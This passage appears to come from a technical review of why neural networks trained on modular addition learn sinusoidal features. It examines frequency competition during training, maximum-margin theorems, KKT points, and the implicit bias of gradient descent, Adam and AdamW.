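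In the first step, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction of highest utility, where its output best matches the error that the active neurons leave. When the weights are small, neurons turn much faster than they grow, so each one settles on a direction while it still has almost no effect. The first neuron to reach a length of about 1 becomes active. In the second step, the active neurons together minimize the loss (the squared error). The reduced error changes the utility for the dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats. The predicted loss curve is a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

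*Alternating Gradient Flows* replaces one-hot inputs with a more general encoding to make the order of the frequencies predictable. The encoding represents the number a by a fixed list x of p numbers, shifted cyclically by a places. The network has to output x shifted by a + b places. The highest utility available at a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in x, which is the size of its Fourier coefficient.

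The main experiment uses p = 20 and a list x made of three cosines, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. A network of 18 squared neurons learned the frequencies in that order. By the end, the neurons had formed groups with one frequency each, and the phases within each group were spread out. Running the two-step procedure from the same starting weights closely reproduced this sequence.

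The theory also gives the loss at each plateau. The loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56 after the network learns the first frequency, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. Halving a frequency's strength divides its utility by eight, so a dormant neuron of the same length takes about eight times as long to become active.

One-hot inputs contain every frequency in equal strength, so all frequencies have the same maximum utility. The order in which the network learns them therefore depends on the lengths and directions of the neurons' initial weights.

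Starting weights matter even when the strengths differ. *Alternating Gradient Flows* states in its Theorem 5.1 that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency, but a short calculation contradicts this. Take a pure neuron at frequency 3 in the experiment, and set its utility to 1. A pure neuron at frequency 1 then has a utility of 8. Moving 1 percent of the first neuron's power to frequency 1 gives

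0.99^1.5 + 8 × 0.01^1.5 = 0.985 + 0.008 = 0.993

This is less than 1, so a small move towards the stronger frequency lowers the utility, and the neuron stays at frequency 3. The stronger frequency still appears first, because neurons that start close enough to it grow faster. But the frequency a dormant neuron turns to depends partly on its starting mixture, so it is not always the strongest one.

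The theory still lacks a general proof that real training follows the two steps as the starting weights shrink. The analysis of modular addition also assumes that a whole group of neurons with the same frequency becomes active at once, while the procedure activates them one by one.

### The race on finite groups

In their later paper on groups, He and colleagues prove that, for any finite group, each neuron converges from its starting mixture to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. This happens with probability 1 over the random starting weights. In their setup, they train only the directions of each neuron's three weight vectors, hold the lengths fixed, and use a small common factor to keep the outputs near zero.

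This theorem applies more broadly than the one by Morwani and colleagues because it places no condition on the characters and doesn't require the representations to be real.

For a representation of dimension 3, the corresponding part of a weight vector is a 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients. He et al. prove that training reduces this matrix to rank one, so a single column and a single row determine all nine entries. The output matrix also becomes a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For addition mod p, the matrices are single complex numbers, so this condition reduces to phase alignment.

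He, Wang and colleagues (2026) sketch the proof in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*. While the network's output is near zero, each neuron climbs an energy function that multiplies its three matrices together. It could stop at several kinds of points, including mixtures of representations and matrices of higher rank. But the undesirable points are either unstable, so that almost any displacement makes the neuron move away, or reachable only from exceptional starting weights. A random start therefore avoids them.

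Because the lengths are fixed, when one frequency takes up more of a vector's length, less remains for the others. For commutative groups such as addition mod p, the later paper also proves that the initially dominant representation stays dominant while the others shrink exponentially fast. If the starting directions are uniformly random, every nontrivial representation is equally likely to be the dominant one.

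He and colleagues trained only the directions for the first 10,000 steps of their experiment on the group of 21 elements. The 512 neurons converged to their representations while the loss stayed near 3.04, the value for guessing at random among 21 answers. The loss fell once the researchers began to train the scales.

This shows that the features can form while the loss barely falls, but the separation into stages comes from the training procedure. The loss could barely have fallen earlier, because the procedure held the output scale close to zero. Ordinary training changes directions and scales together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the two stages overlap there.

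The theorem about the second stage is also limited because it explains the network's growing confidence without showing that the network approaches a maximum-margin solution. It assumes that all neurons share one scale and that the network already ranks every right answer first. The shared scale then grows at least logarithmically with time, and the loss approaches zero. But multiplying every neuron's output by the same factor doesn't change the normalized margin. To approach a maximum-margin solution, the neurons' relative sizes or directions would have to change.

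### Competition in a shared table

The competition described so far takes place within individual neurons. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a network in which the frequencies share a common resource. The network represents each number as a trainable vector of 128 entries and passes the vectors for a and b through two layers of 100 neurons. The table of vectors initially contains every frequency, but only three to five remain after training with strong weight decay.

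Ding and colleagues tested whether the starting strengths mattered by training 50 networks from each of 10 random starting tables, varying the other weights and the training data. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting table survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They also found evidence that the link is causal. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

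A classifier that used a frequency's starting strength and early rate of change predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and always predicting extinction would be right 83 to 90 percent of the time if the data kept the natural proportions of surviving and extinct frequencies. The correlation and the interventions are therefore better evidence.

The same starting table led to different surviving frequencies in different runs, so the table alone doesn't determine which ones survive. In another test, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies substantial strength and set all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived a frequency from near zero instead of keeping the second, which a simple advantage in initial strength can't explain.

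The frequencies also affect one another in this network. Ding and colleagues fitted the frequencies' strengths over the course of training with linear equations, in which each strength's rate of change depends on the strengths of the others. The equations still fitted well with most of the coefficients set to zero. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other and some hindered each other. The equations of He and colleagues have no such interactions, but they cover only the earliest stage of training, in a network without a shared table. Ding and colleagues' equations were fitted to measured curves rather than derived from the loss.

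The starting weights gave some frequencies an advantage, but weight decay determined how many survived. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on unseen pairs. As Ding and colleagues increased it from zero, fewer survived.

### What defenders of the margin account can answer

A defender of the margin theorem can use the critics' own result to answer the charge that the theorem doesn't describe how training reaches a solution. In a remark in the first paper, He and colleagues note that early training with small weights is equivalent to maximizing the average margin, and that this connects their work to the theorem. The frequencies therefore compete under the same objective that Morwani and colleagues maximize in their proof, so the neurons take the same shape whichever frequency wins.

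This reply works for single neurons but not for the whole network. The average margin is highest when every neuron is optimal, even if they all have the same frequency. Including every frequency in equal shares improves only the smallest margin over all inputs, and the equations for early training contain nothing that corresponds to that margin. If trained networks come closer to equal shares than random assignment would, later training must be responsible.

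He and colleagues also object to the non-standard penalty, but the cubes in that penalty affect only how neurons combine. The margin account also doesn't require small starting weights, and it offers a possible reason why traces of the losing frequencies disappear after the race. When part of the addition table is missing from the training data, He and colleagues attribute this disappearance to weight decay, which is itself a penalty on the norm.

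The two accounts make different predictions for A5, a group of 60 rearrangements. Maximum-margin networks for this group leave out the 5-dimensional representation. But the later paper's energy function for early training has a stable maximum at every nontrivial representation, so some random starts must lead to 5-dimensional neurons. As training continues, those neurons' share of the network's weight should shrink towards zero if margin maximization takes over, but stay substantial if the starting weights determine each neuron's representation.

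## Whether gradient training leads to the maximum margin

The theorem about maximum-margin networks does not involve training, so it explains the sinusoids in trained networks only if a second result shows that training ends near the maximum margin. Morwani and colleagues write that solutions without Fourier structure "have lower margin and thus are not reached by training", and Li and colleagues also present their theorem as an explanation of what gradient descent learns. The step from lower margin to not being reached relies on general theorems about implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. These theorems support part of this step, but none shows that gradient descent takes a squared network of finite width to the maximum margin.

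### The minimum of a penalized loss

Morwani and colleagues use a theorem from *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which shows that minimizing the penalized loss gives the maximum margin as the penalty's weight approaches zero. The theorem holds for any norm and any homogeneous network that can fit the data, so it covers the squared network with the L2,3 norm.

The idea of the proof is that a network with a larger normalized margin can reach the same loss with smaller weights. A network of degree 3 with normalized margin γ and norm ρ has a margin of γρ³, and its loss is roughly e^(−γρ³). With a cubic penalty of λρ³, the total is about

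e^(−γρ³) + λρ³

For p = 7 and λ = 0.000001, choosing the best ρ brings this down to 0.00063 for a maximum-margin network, but only to 0.0013 for the balanced memorizing network. The rough formula ignores constant factors, such as the number of examples, but these stop mattering as λ shrinks, because the best ρ grows without limit and the exponential outweighs them.

The theorem is about the global minimum, the lowest point of the whole penalized loss. Gradient descent follows the slope down from its starting point, so when the loss has many valleys, it can stop in one that is not the lowest. Wei and colleagues leave networks of finite size to future work.

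They prove a lower bound on the margin of a network whose penalized loss is close to the minimum, but the bound is too weak to exclude the memorizing network. When the power in the penalty equals the degree of the network, and λ is suitably small, a network whose penalized loss is at most α times the minimum has a margin of at least γ*/(10α), for α up to 2. Even at α = 1, this bound is only 10 percent of γ*. The memorizing network's margin is above that, at 46 percent of γ* for p = 7 and 17 percent for p = 71.

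The rough formula suggests that training would have to come very close to the minimum penalized loss to reach the maximum margin. For very small λ, the lowest penalized loss a network can reach is proportional to 1/γ. For p = 71, a network with equal shares of 34 of the 35 frequencies has 97 percent of γ*, so its penalized loss is only about 3 percent above the minimum, and adding the last frequency would lower it very little.

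### How slowly the margin grows

The question has a complete answer for linear models, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with no penalty on the weights, converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution under the Euclidean norm. The loss falls exponentially as the margins grow, so once the weights are large, the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the gradient. The weights therefore end up as a combination of those examples with nonnegative coefficients, which in a linear model is enough to maximize the margin.

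The convergence is very slow. For almost all data sets, the weights at time t are log t times a fixed maximum-margin vector, plus a remainder that stays bounded but doesn't vanish. The remainder matters less over time only because log t keeps growing. The gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t.

A model with two weights and two examples illustrates this. Its output is w₁ on the first example and 2w₂ on the second, both outputs should be positive, and the loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). If both weights start at zero, gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, gives w₁ = log(1+t) and 2w₂ = log(1+4t) at time t. The normalized margin is largest when the two outputs are equal, but the second output stays ahead of the first by a gap that approaches log 4.

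| Training time | Loss | Normalized margin, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 95.9% |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.0% |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 99.0% |

To halve the remaining gap, we have to square the training time.

For modular addition, the linear theorem applies only if we freeze each neuron's input weights u and v and train the output weights w. Gradient descent then finds the output weights that maximize the margin for those neurons. The theorem doesn't explain how training turns u and v into sinusoids, because it requires them to stay fixed.

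Larger steps can speed up the growth of the margin. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) study how the rate depends on the step size and on how fast the loss falls off in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the normalized margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than ordinary floating-point numbers can represent.

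### Why the margin rises in a homogeneous network

Lyu and Li's main theorem covers nonlinear networks, including the squared network on the full addition table. It assumes that the network is homogeneous and that the total loss falls below log 2 at some point, which ensures that every answer is right. On the full table, that means an average loss below 0.014 for p = 7 and below 0.00014 for p = 71. The theorem describes only training after the loss crosses this threshold.

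The argument is short enough to give here for gradient flow. Let q stand for the lead of the right answer over one wrong answer on one input pair. For p = 7, there are 49 × 6 = 294 such leads, and the smallest is the margin. When the loss is small, it is very close to

L = Σ e^(−q)

log(1/L) is a smoothed version of the margin. It never exceeds the smallest lead and is at most log 294 ≈ 5.7 below it. Dividing it by the cube of the Euclidean norm ρ gives the smoothed normalized margin, log(1/L)/ρ³.

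At any moment, split the movement of the weights into an outward speed x, which makes ρ larger, and a sideways speed y, which changes the direction of the weights. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate x² + y². Because the network has degree 3, moving outward raises each lead q at the rate 3q/ρ, and therefore

x = (3/ρ) Σ q e^(−q) ≥ (3/ρ) L log(1/L)

The inequality holds because every lead is at least log(1/L). We can now compare the growth of the two parts of the smoothed normalized margin:

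- log(1/L) grows at a relative rate of (x² + y²)/(L log(1/L)), which is at least 3x/ρ + 3y²/(ρx).
- ρ³ grows at a relative rate of 3x/ρ.

Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that the smoothed normalized margin grows at a relative rate of at least 3y²/(ρx). This bound is never negative, so the smoothed margin cannot fall, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. The ordinary normalized margin can fall briefly, but the difference between the two margins shrinks to zero as ρ grows.

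Lyu and Li prove the same for gradient descent with small enough steps, provided the network is smooth, which the squared network is. They also show that the norm of a degree-3 network grows as the cube root of log t, so it increases by only about 26 percent between times 10³ and 10⁶.

However, the normalized margin may rise without reaching its maximum. It must converge because it can't exceed that maximum, but the proof shows only that its limit is at least its starting value.

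### What the limit guarantees

Lyu and Li do identify one property of the limit. Maximizing the normalized margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights for which every lead is at least 1. A KKT point of this problem, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a set of weights with two properties:

- Every lead is at least 1.
- The weights are a combination, with nonnegative coefficients, of the gradients of the leads that equal exactly 1.

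These conditions hold exactly when no small change in the weights can raise the normalized margin to first order, that is, by an amount proportional to the size of the change. Every maximum-margin network is a KKT point once we scale its margin to 1, but there can be many other KKT points.

Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point. They also construct a smooth homogeneous function for which the weights circle forever without settling on one direction. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) prove that the weights of a broad class of homogeneous networks do converge in direction under gradient flow.

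Most experiments on modular addition train with weight decay, which leads to a similar condition. *ImpMIA* (2025), which describes an attack for identifying a network's training examples, notes that when such training converges, the weights are again a combination of margin gradients. This is also only a first-order condition.

Later work has extended the theorem to more networks and training methods without strengthening this conclusion. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Once such a network separates the data strongly enough, its normalized margin rises almost steadily and its weights converge in direction to a KKT point. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *Implicit Bias of Mirror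 Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) prove results about KKT points for optimizers other than plain gradient descent.

A KKT point may not even be a local optimum, so some arbitrarily small changes to the weights may raise the normalized margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro gave examples of this in 2022. A simple example in modular addition is a network with two identical groups of six neurons, all with the same frequency and length, and with the phases that make each group compute a clean cosine of a+b−c. The next calculations show that this network is a KKT point. If we lengthen one group by 10 percent and shorten the other by 12.5 percent, the sum of the cubed lengths stays almost exactly the same, and so do the outputs. But the squared Euclidean norm falls by 1.2 percent, so the normalized margin rises. Smaller changes of the same kind also raise it, but the gain is proportional to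 the square of the change, so it doesn't show up in the first-order conditions.

### KKT points of the addition table

No published work seems to classify the KKT points of modular addition. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still described how gradient training selects Fourier features as unclear. But the symmetry of the table lets us check some networks by hand. The checks below are for the squared network on the full table, with the Euclidean norm that Lyu and Li use.

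The balanced memorizing network is not a KKT point. Let its nonzero entries have size β. For one input pair, subtract a small ε from the plus neuron's output weight for every wrong answer, and add ε to the minus neuron's. On that pair, the plus neuron's square is 4β² and the minus neuron's is zero, so every wrong output falls by 4β²ε. On every other pair, the two squares are equal and the changes cancel. If we do this for all the pairs, the right answer's lead increases on every pair in proportion to ε, while the squared norm increases only in proportion to ε². A small enough ε therefore raises the normalized margin, so gradient flow can't converge to this network.

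A slightly different memorizing network is a KKT point, so this result supports the margin account less than it seems to. We get this network by subtracting the mean of each weight vector from its entries, so that they sum to zero. For p = 5, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The right answer's output still exceeds every wrong answer's by the same amount on every input pair, so we can give all these differences equal coefficients in the KKT condition.

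With equal coefficients, the combined gradient for each neuron is the gradient of its score, which is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

The gradient at frequency j in one of a neuron's weight vectors depends on the product of the amplitudes at j in the other two. In the shifted network, all the nonzero frequencies have the same amplitude and aligned phases, so each neuron's gradient points in the same direction as its weights, as the KKT condition requires.

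Each neuron in this network contains every frequency at equal strength, so none is Fourier-sparse. Under the L2,3 norm, the network has 58 percent of the maximum margin for p = 7 and 17 percent for p = 71. Convergence to a KKT point therefore doesn't imply sinusoids, even on the full table with squared neurons. Training from small random weights is unlikely to end at this network, because the frequencies in each neuron would have to stay exactly tied. In the equations of He and colleagues, any frequency that becomes stronger than the rest also grows faster. But this argument depends on the path of training, so it relies partly on the rival explanation.

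### A network with one frequency can be a KKT point

A network with too few frequencies can also satisfy the KKT conditions. One example has six neurons of the same frequency and length, with phases that make the network's outputs proportional to cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p). Suppose gradient flow starts from this network, which gets every answer right. Its outputs depend only on a+b−c, and so do the errors that drive the gradient. A frequency that is missing from a neuron has zero amplitude in all three of its weight vectors. The product of any two of these amplitudes is zero, so the gradient at that frequency is also zero. The frequency that is present grows equally in all six neurons. The weights therefore grow without changing direction, and the loss tends to zero.

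By Lyu and Li's theorem, that fixed direction must belong to a KKT point. For p = 71, this network's margin under the L2,3 norm is only 0.39 percent of γ*. Adding neurons with zero weights doesn't change this, because their gradients are also zero. Such a KKT point therefore exists at every width from six neurons up. The same argument works for any set of frequencies. If we start with a balanced group of neurons for each frequency in the set, gradient flow never adds another frequency, and the weights approach a KKT point that uses only frequencies from the set.

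Real networks start with small amounts of every frequency, so we also need to know whether a small amount of a missing frequency would grow. If the amount is small enough, it would not grow fast enough to matter. Adding a neuron of length ε changes the average leads in proportion to ε³ but increases the squared norm by ε². When ε is very small, the increase in the norm outweighs any gain in the average leads, so the normalized margin falls.

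Late in training, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the wrong answers whose scores are closest to the right answer's. When frequency 1 dominates, these are the right answer's two neighbours. The relative growth rate of a neuron with frequency ζ is then proportional to its length multiplied by 1 − cos(2πζ/p). For p = 7, this factor is 0.377 for frequency 1 and 1.901 for frequency 3. At equal length, frequency-3 neurons therefore have about five times the relative growth rate, because they separate the right answer from its neighbours much better. A balanced group of them gains on the frequency-1 neurons if its neurons are more than about 20 percent as long, and otherwise falls behind.

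For p = 71, the threshold is much lower. A group at frequency 35 needs neurons only 0.2 percent as long as those at frequency 1, because frequency 1 separates neighbouring answers poorly. The worst KKT points are therefore easy to leave when the modulus is large. Because a network can be stuck at 0.39 percent of γ*, the general theorem can't rule out training ending there, although this may not happen often. The final direction can also depend on how much of each frequency is present when the network first fits the data.

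The slow growth of the norm also restricts how far training can move towards any of these limits. Suppose that for p = 7, the frequency-3 neurons are 10 percent as long as the frequency-1 neurons. This is below the threshold, so the ratio should eventually fall towards zero. But when the frequency-1 neurons have doubled in length, it has fallen only to 6.7 percent. Since the norm grows as the cube root of log t, a doubling that starts at about time 10³ would finish at about time 10²⁴. A network trained without a penalty may therefore keep a mixture of frequencies and neither reach the maximum margin nor come close to a KKT point.

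### Infinitely wide networks

The strongest results on reaching the global maximum concern networks with infinitely many neurons. Chizat and Bach proved one in 2020. In *Gradient descent for wide two-layer neural networks*, Bach (2020) summarizes it as fully describing the limit of gradient flow as a maximum-margin classifier. Wei and colleagues proved a related result for training with a penalty. They add a very small number of new random neurons throughout training. They show that the penalized loss then comes within any chosen distance of its global minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy.

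Both results are for networks of degree 2, such as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Doubling a neuron's length quadruples both its effect on the outputs and its contribution to the squared Euclidean norm. We can therefore describe the network by how much squared length it has in each direction. The outputs and the squared norm are both linear in these amounts, which makes the problem convex, so every local optimum is global. If a network isn't optimal, adding even a tiny neuron in some direction would improve it. With infinitely many neurons, some neuron is already close to that direction, and its relative growth rate doesn't depend on its size, so it can grow as large as needed from any starting length.

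The squared network has degree 3, and both parts of this argument fail. A neuron's effect on the outputs grows as the cube of its length, while its contribution to the squared norm grows as the square, so very small neurons affect the outputs little for the norm they add. A neuron's relative growth rate is also proportional to its length. An infinitely wide network would have a neuron in every direction, but the small ones could still stay small relative to the others, as they do when one frequency dominates.

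The two halves of the margin explanation cover different networks. The training results cover networks of degree 2, including ReLU networks, but nobody has worked out the maximum-margin ReLU network for modular addition. Morwani and colleagues have worked out the maximum-margin solution for the squared network, but no corresponding training result exists for it.

Results for finite networks hold only for special data. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the global maximum margin at any width for networks with a variant of ReLU, but only on symmetric data that a linear model can separate. The addition table doesn't qualify, because a linear model can't solve it. Such a model scores each answer by adding one term for a and one for b. Averaged over the table, the right answer's score then equals the score of the answer one place away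 from it, so the right answer can't score higher on every pair.

For degrees above 2, the available theorem covers the beginning of training. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, show that if the starting weights are small enough, they approximately converge in direction while still small. The limiting directions are again KKT points, but of a different problem, maximizing the correlation between the outputs and the right answers. For the squared network, this is close to the early stage He and colleagues analyze. Lyu and Li's theorem applies only after the network has learned the whole table, when most neurons may already have a single frequency.

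The L2,3 norm would remove part of the difficulty with degree 3, because shrinking a neuron's weights would reduce its contribution to the norm and its effect on the outputs in the same proportion. A balanced group of neurons at a missing frequency could then raise the margin of a one-frequency network, however small their weights were.

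## Whether the theorem's norm is the one that training limits

The theorem uses the L2,3 norm, which matches the degree of the network and which Edelman and colleagues describe as natural for squared neurons. The norm is also non-standard, as He and colleagues object, and ordinary training limits the Euclidean norm instead. Weight decay penalizes the Euclidean norm directly, and Lyu and Li's theorem about training without a penalty also concerns that norm. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studies the same kind of network, attributes the choice of the L2,3 norm to the difficulty of proving results for the Euclidean norm.

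### The cost of splitting a neuron

Let c be the cube of a neuron's length. The L2,3 norm limits the sum of the c's. The Euclidean norm limits the sum of the squared lengths, which is the sum of c^(2/3). If we split a neuron into n equal copies without changing the output, each copy has a cubed length of c/n. The L2,3 total stays at c, but the Euclidean total becomes

n × (c/n)^(2/3) = n^(1/3) × c^(2/3)

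Splitting a neuron into eight copies doubles its squared Euclidean norm. If a network has n neurons of equal length, its normalized margin under the Euclidean norm is its normalized margin under the L2,3 norm divided by √n.

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that when many small ReLU networks of L layers run in parallel, weight decay limits the sum of their sizes, each raised to the power 2/L. With three layers the exponent is 2/3, as it is here.

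### Where the proof breaks

The certificate requires a network with the highest possible average class-weighted margin. Under the Euclidean norm, only a network with a single nonzero neuron achieves that margin.

A single squared neuron can't solve the task. It multiplies its output vector w by a square, which is never negative, so it gives the same answer, the position of w's largest entry, for every input pair where the square isn't zero. Reweighting the examples or the wrong answers doesn't help, because a single neuron still attains the best average under any such weights. This version of the certificate therefore can't be completed under the Euclidean norm.

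The argument for single-frequency neurons also weakens under the Euclidean norm. A neuron of length 1 with its power split equally between two frequencies has 71 percent of the top score S. We can replace it with two neurons, one for each frequency, each with half the squared length. Their combined score is still 2 × 0.5^1.5 = 0.71 of S, and the squared Euclidean norm is still 1, but the sum of the cubed lengths falls from 1 to 0.71. Separating the frequencies therefore raises the score achievable at a fixed L2,3 norm, but not at a fixed Euclidean norm.

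Pure neurons probably still have an advantage under the Euclidean norm, though nobody seems to have proved it. A mixed neuron multiplies waves of different frequencies together. These products average to zero over the table, but they disturb the outputs on individual pairs, so other neurons have to cancel them.

### Fewer frequencies can win

The table compares five networks for p = 71 to check whether the theorem's networks at least have large margins under the Euclidean norm. Each sinusoidal network has six equal neurons per frequency, with phases chosen so that only the cos(A+B−C) term remains. The table gives margins as shares of γ*, the maximum margin under the L2,3 norm.

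| Network for p = 71 | Neurons | Normalized margin, L2,3 | Normalized margin, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 6 | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| Frequencies 1, 8 and 22 | 18 | 28% | 6.6% |
| Frequencies 1, 20, 23, 26, 30, 32 and 34 | 42 | 75% | 11.5% |
| All 35 frequencies | 210 | 100% | 6.9% |
| Balanced memorizing network | 10,082 | 17% | 0.16% |

Under the Euclidean norm, the network with seven frequencies has a margin two thirds higher than the network with all 35. Adding the other 28 frequencies raises the L2,3 margin by a third but requires five times as many neurons.

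No arrangement of the 35 frequencies can close this gap. In a network that reaches γ*, the unwanted terms at each frequency must cancel exactly. For each neuron, let x = e^(i(θᵤ+θᵥ)) and y = e^(i(θᵤ−θᵥ)). If we weight the neurons of one frequency by their cubed lengths, exact cancellation makes the six functions 1, x, x², y, xy and x²y orthogonal. Since these functions all have absolute value 1, no neuron can have more than a sixth of the total weight. Six equal neurons per frequency therefore give the smallest Euclidean norm, and every network that reaches γ* has a Euclidean normalized margin of at most γ*/√(3(p−1)), which is 6.9 percent of γ* for p = 71.

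So for p = 71, no network has the maximum margin under both norms. Whether fewer frequencies give a larger margin under the Euclidean norm depends on the modulus. For p = 7, balanced groups at all three frequencies reach 23.6 percent of γ*, slightly more than the 23.1 percent that two frequencies reach with the best split between them.

The maximum margin under the Euclidean norm is unknown. The network with seven frequencies gives only a lower bound, and a network with uneven or incomplete groups may have a larger margin. Nobody has proved that the best network has single-frequency neurons or determined how many frequencies it uses.

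### ReLU networks have the right norm but no theorem

A ReLU network with one hidden layer has degree 2, which matches the Euclidean norm, so splitting a neuron does not increase the norm. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) compares the effect of weight decay on such a network to that of the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute values rather than squares. Ordinary weight decay thus does for ReLU neurons what the L2,3 penalty does for squared neurons.

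A wide enough ReLU network can also combine the neurons in the way needed to complete the certificate. We can take any neuron with the highest average score and relabel the numbers by shifting a by s, b by t and c by s + t, then multiplying all the labels by a nonzero k mod p. The addition table stays the same, so each relabelled neuron has the same score. There are p² choices for the shifts and p−1 for k, which gives 294 neurons for p = 7 and 352,870 for p = 71. In the sum of all these neurons, the output for c depends only on whether c is the right answer, so every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie.

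The best single neuron for ReLU is still undetermined, because the Fourier formula for a neuron's score doesn't apply. ReLU also introduces multiples of a neuron's frequency, so the best neuron may be close to a sinusoid but not exactly one.

Existing proofs for ReLU networks show that certain weights solve the task, but not that those weights have the largest margin. Wang and colleagues prove that single-frequency ReLU neurons with random input phases and aligned output phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine weights and for two networks that use square waves, which jump between two values, either in the input weights only or in both the input and output weights. All of these networks reach perfect accuracy at infinite width, so accuracy can't be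 used to predict which shape training should produce.

### Adam and the largest weight

Many experiments on modular addition use Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so all the weights move by roughly equal amounts, much as they would if each step used only the gradient's sign. The norm that matches sign-based steps is the maximum-coordinate norm, the largest absolute value of any weight in the network.

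AdamW also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when trained on the full data set, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with each weight's size capped at 1 divided by the weight decay coefficient. A coefficient of 0.1, for example, allows no weight above 10 in absolute value. Adam's push on a weight has a roughly fixed maximum size, while the shrinkage grows with the weight, and the two balance at the cap. AdamW therefore doesn't just add a Euclidean penalty to Adam, even though its shrinkage step looks like ordinary weight decay.

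Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in 2024 that Adam without weight decay maximizes the margin under the maximum-coordinate norm for linear models on separable data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends this to nonlinear networks, including ones with squared neurons, but proves only that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, not that they maximize the margin. The proof assumes binary classification, that the weights converge in direction, and a learning rate that falls faster than t^(−2/3) for a network of degree 3.

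The theorem also leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training continues until the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, and an earlier analysis of this case found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. The relevant norm can therefore depend on how long training runs.

### What a cap on each weight would favour

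The Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, up to a constant factor, so we could compute a neuron's norm frequency by frequency, but it doesn't preserve a vector's largest entry. If we cap the absolute value of each weight at 1, a cosine of amplitude 1 reaches the cap only near its peaks, while a vector of 1s and −1s reaches it everywhere. A neuron's average score is linear in each weight, so under this cap some optimal neuron has every weight equal to 1 or −1.

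For p = 7, let u, v and w all equal 1 at positions 6, 0 and 1, and −1 at the other four. This neuron scores 1.20, while no neuron made of pure sinusoids scores above 0.63 with the same cap. The ±1 neuron is still fairly sparse in frequency, with 84 percent of its nonconstant power at frequency 1. For a large modulus, a square wave has about 81 percent of its power at its main frequency and 9 percent at three times that frequency.

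Unlike the Euclidean norm, the maximum-coordinate norm also favors using more neurons. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that copying neurons lowers it. If we replace each neuron with eight copies and halve all the weights, the output stays the same and the largest weight halves. So a maximum margin under this norm exists only if we fix the width.

At widths that are multiples of p²(p−1), the relabelled neurons again complete the certificate, so every neuron in a maximum-margin network must have the highest score its cap allows. This rules out pure sinusoids. If Adam trained squared neurons to the maximum of its own margin at these widths, it would replace the sinusoids with something closer to square waves.

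Mohamadi and colleagues trained the squared network with gradient descent and a tiny penalty on the maximum-coordinate norm, intended to imitate Adam. As they had predicted from a Fourier construction with 8p neurons, the largest weight did not grow with p. They also proved that any network that fits its training data and has nearly the largest margin under this norm generalizes from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs. Their proof uses sinusoids only to show that a network with a large margin exists, so neither result determines whether the trained neurons are sinusoids or square waves.

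The available evidence from AdamW doesn't show the square waves. He and colleagues trained ReLU networks with AdamW for p = 23, and cosines fitted the example neurons almost perfectly. This suggests the cap had little effect on the shape of the weights, but the comparison isn't exact because the best ReLU neuron under a cap is unknown. A cleaner test would be to train squared neurons with Adam and measure the power at three times each neuron's main frequency. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

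### Muon and the spectral norm

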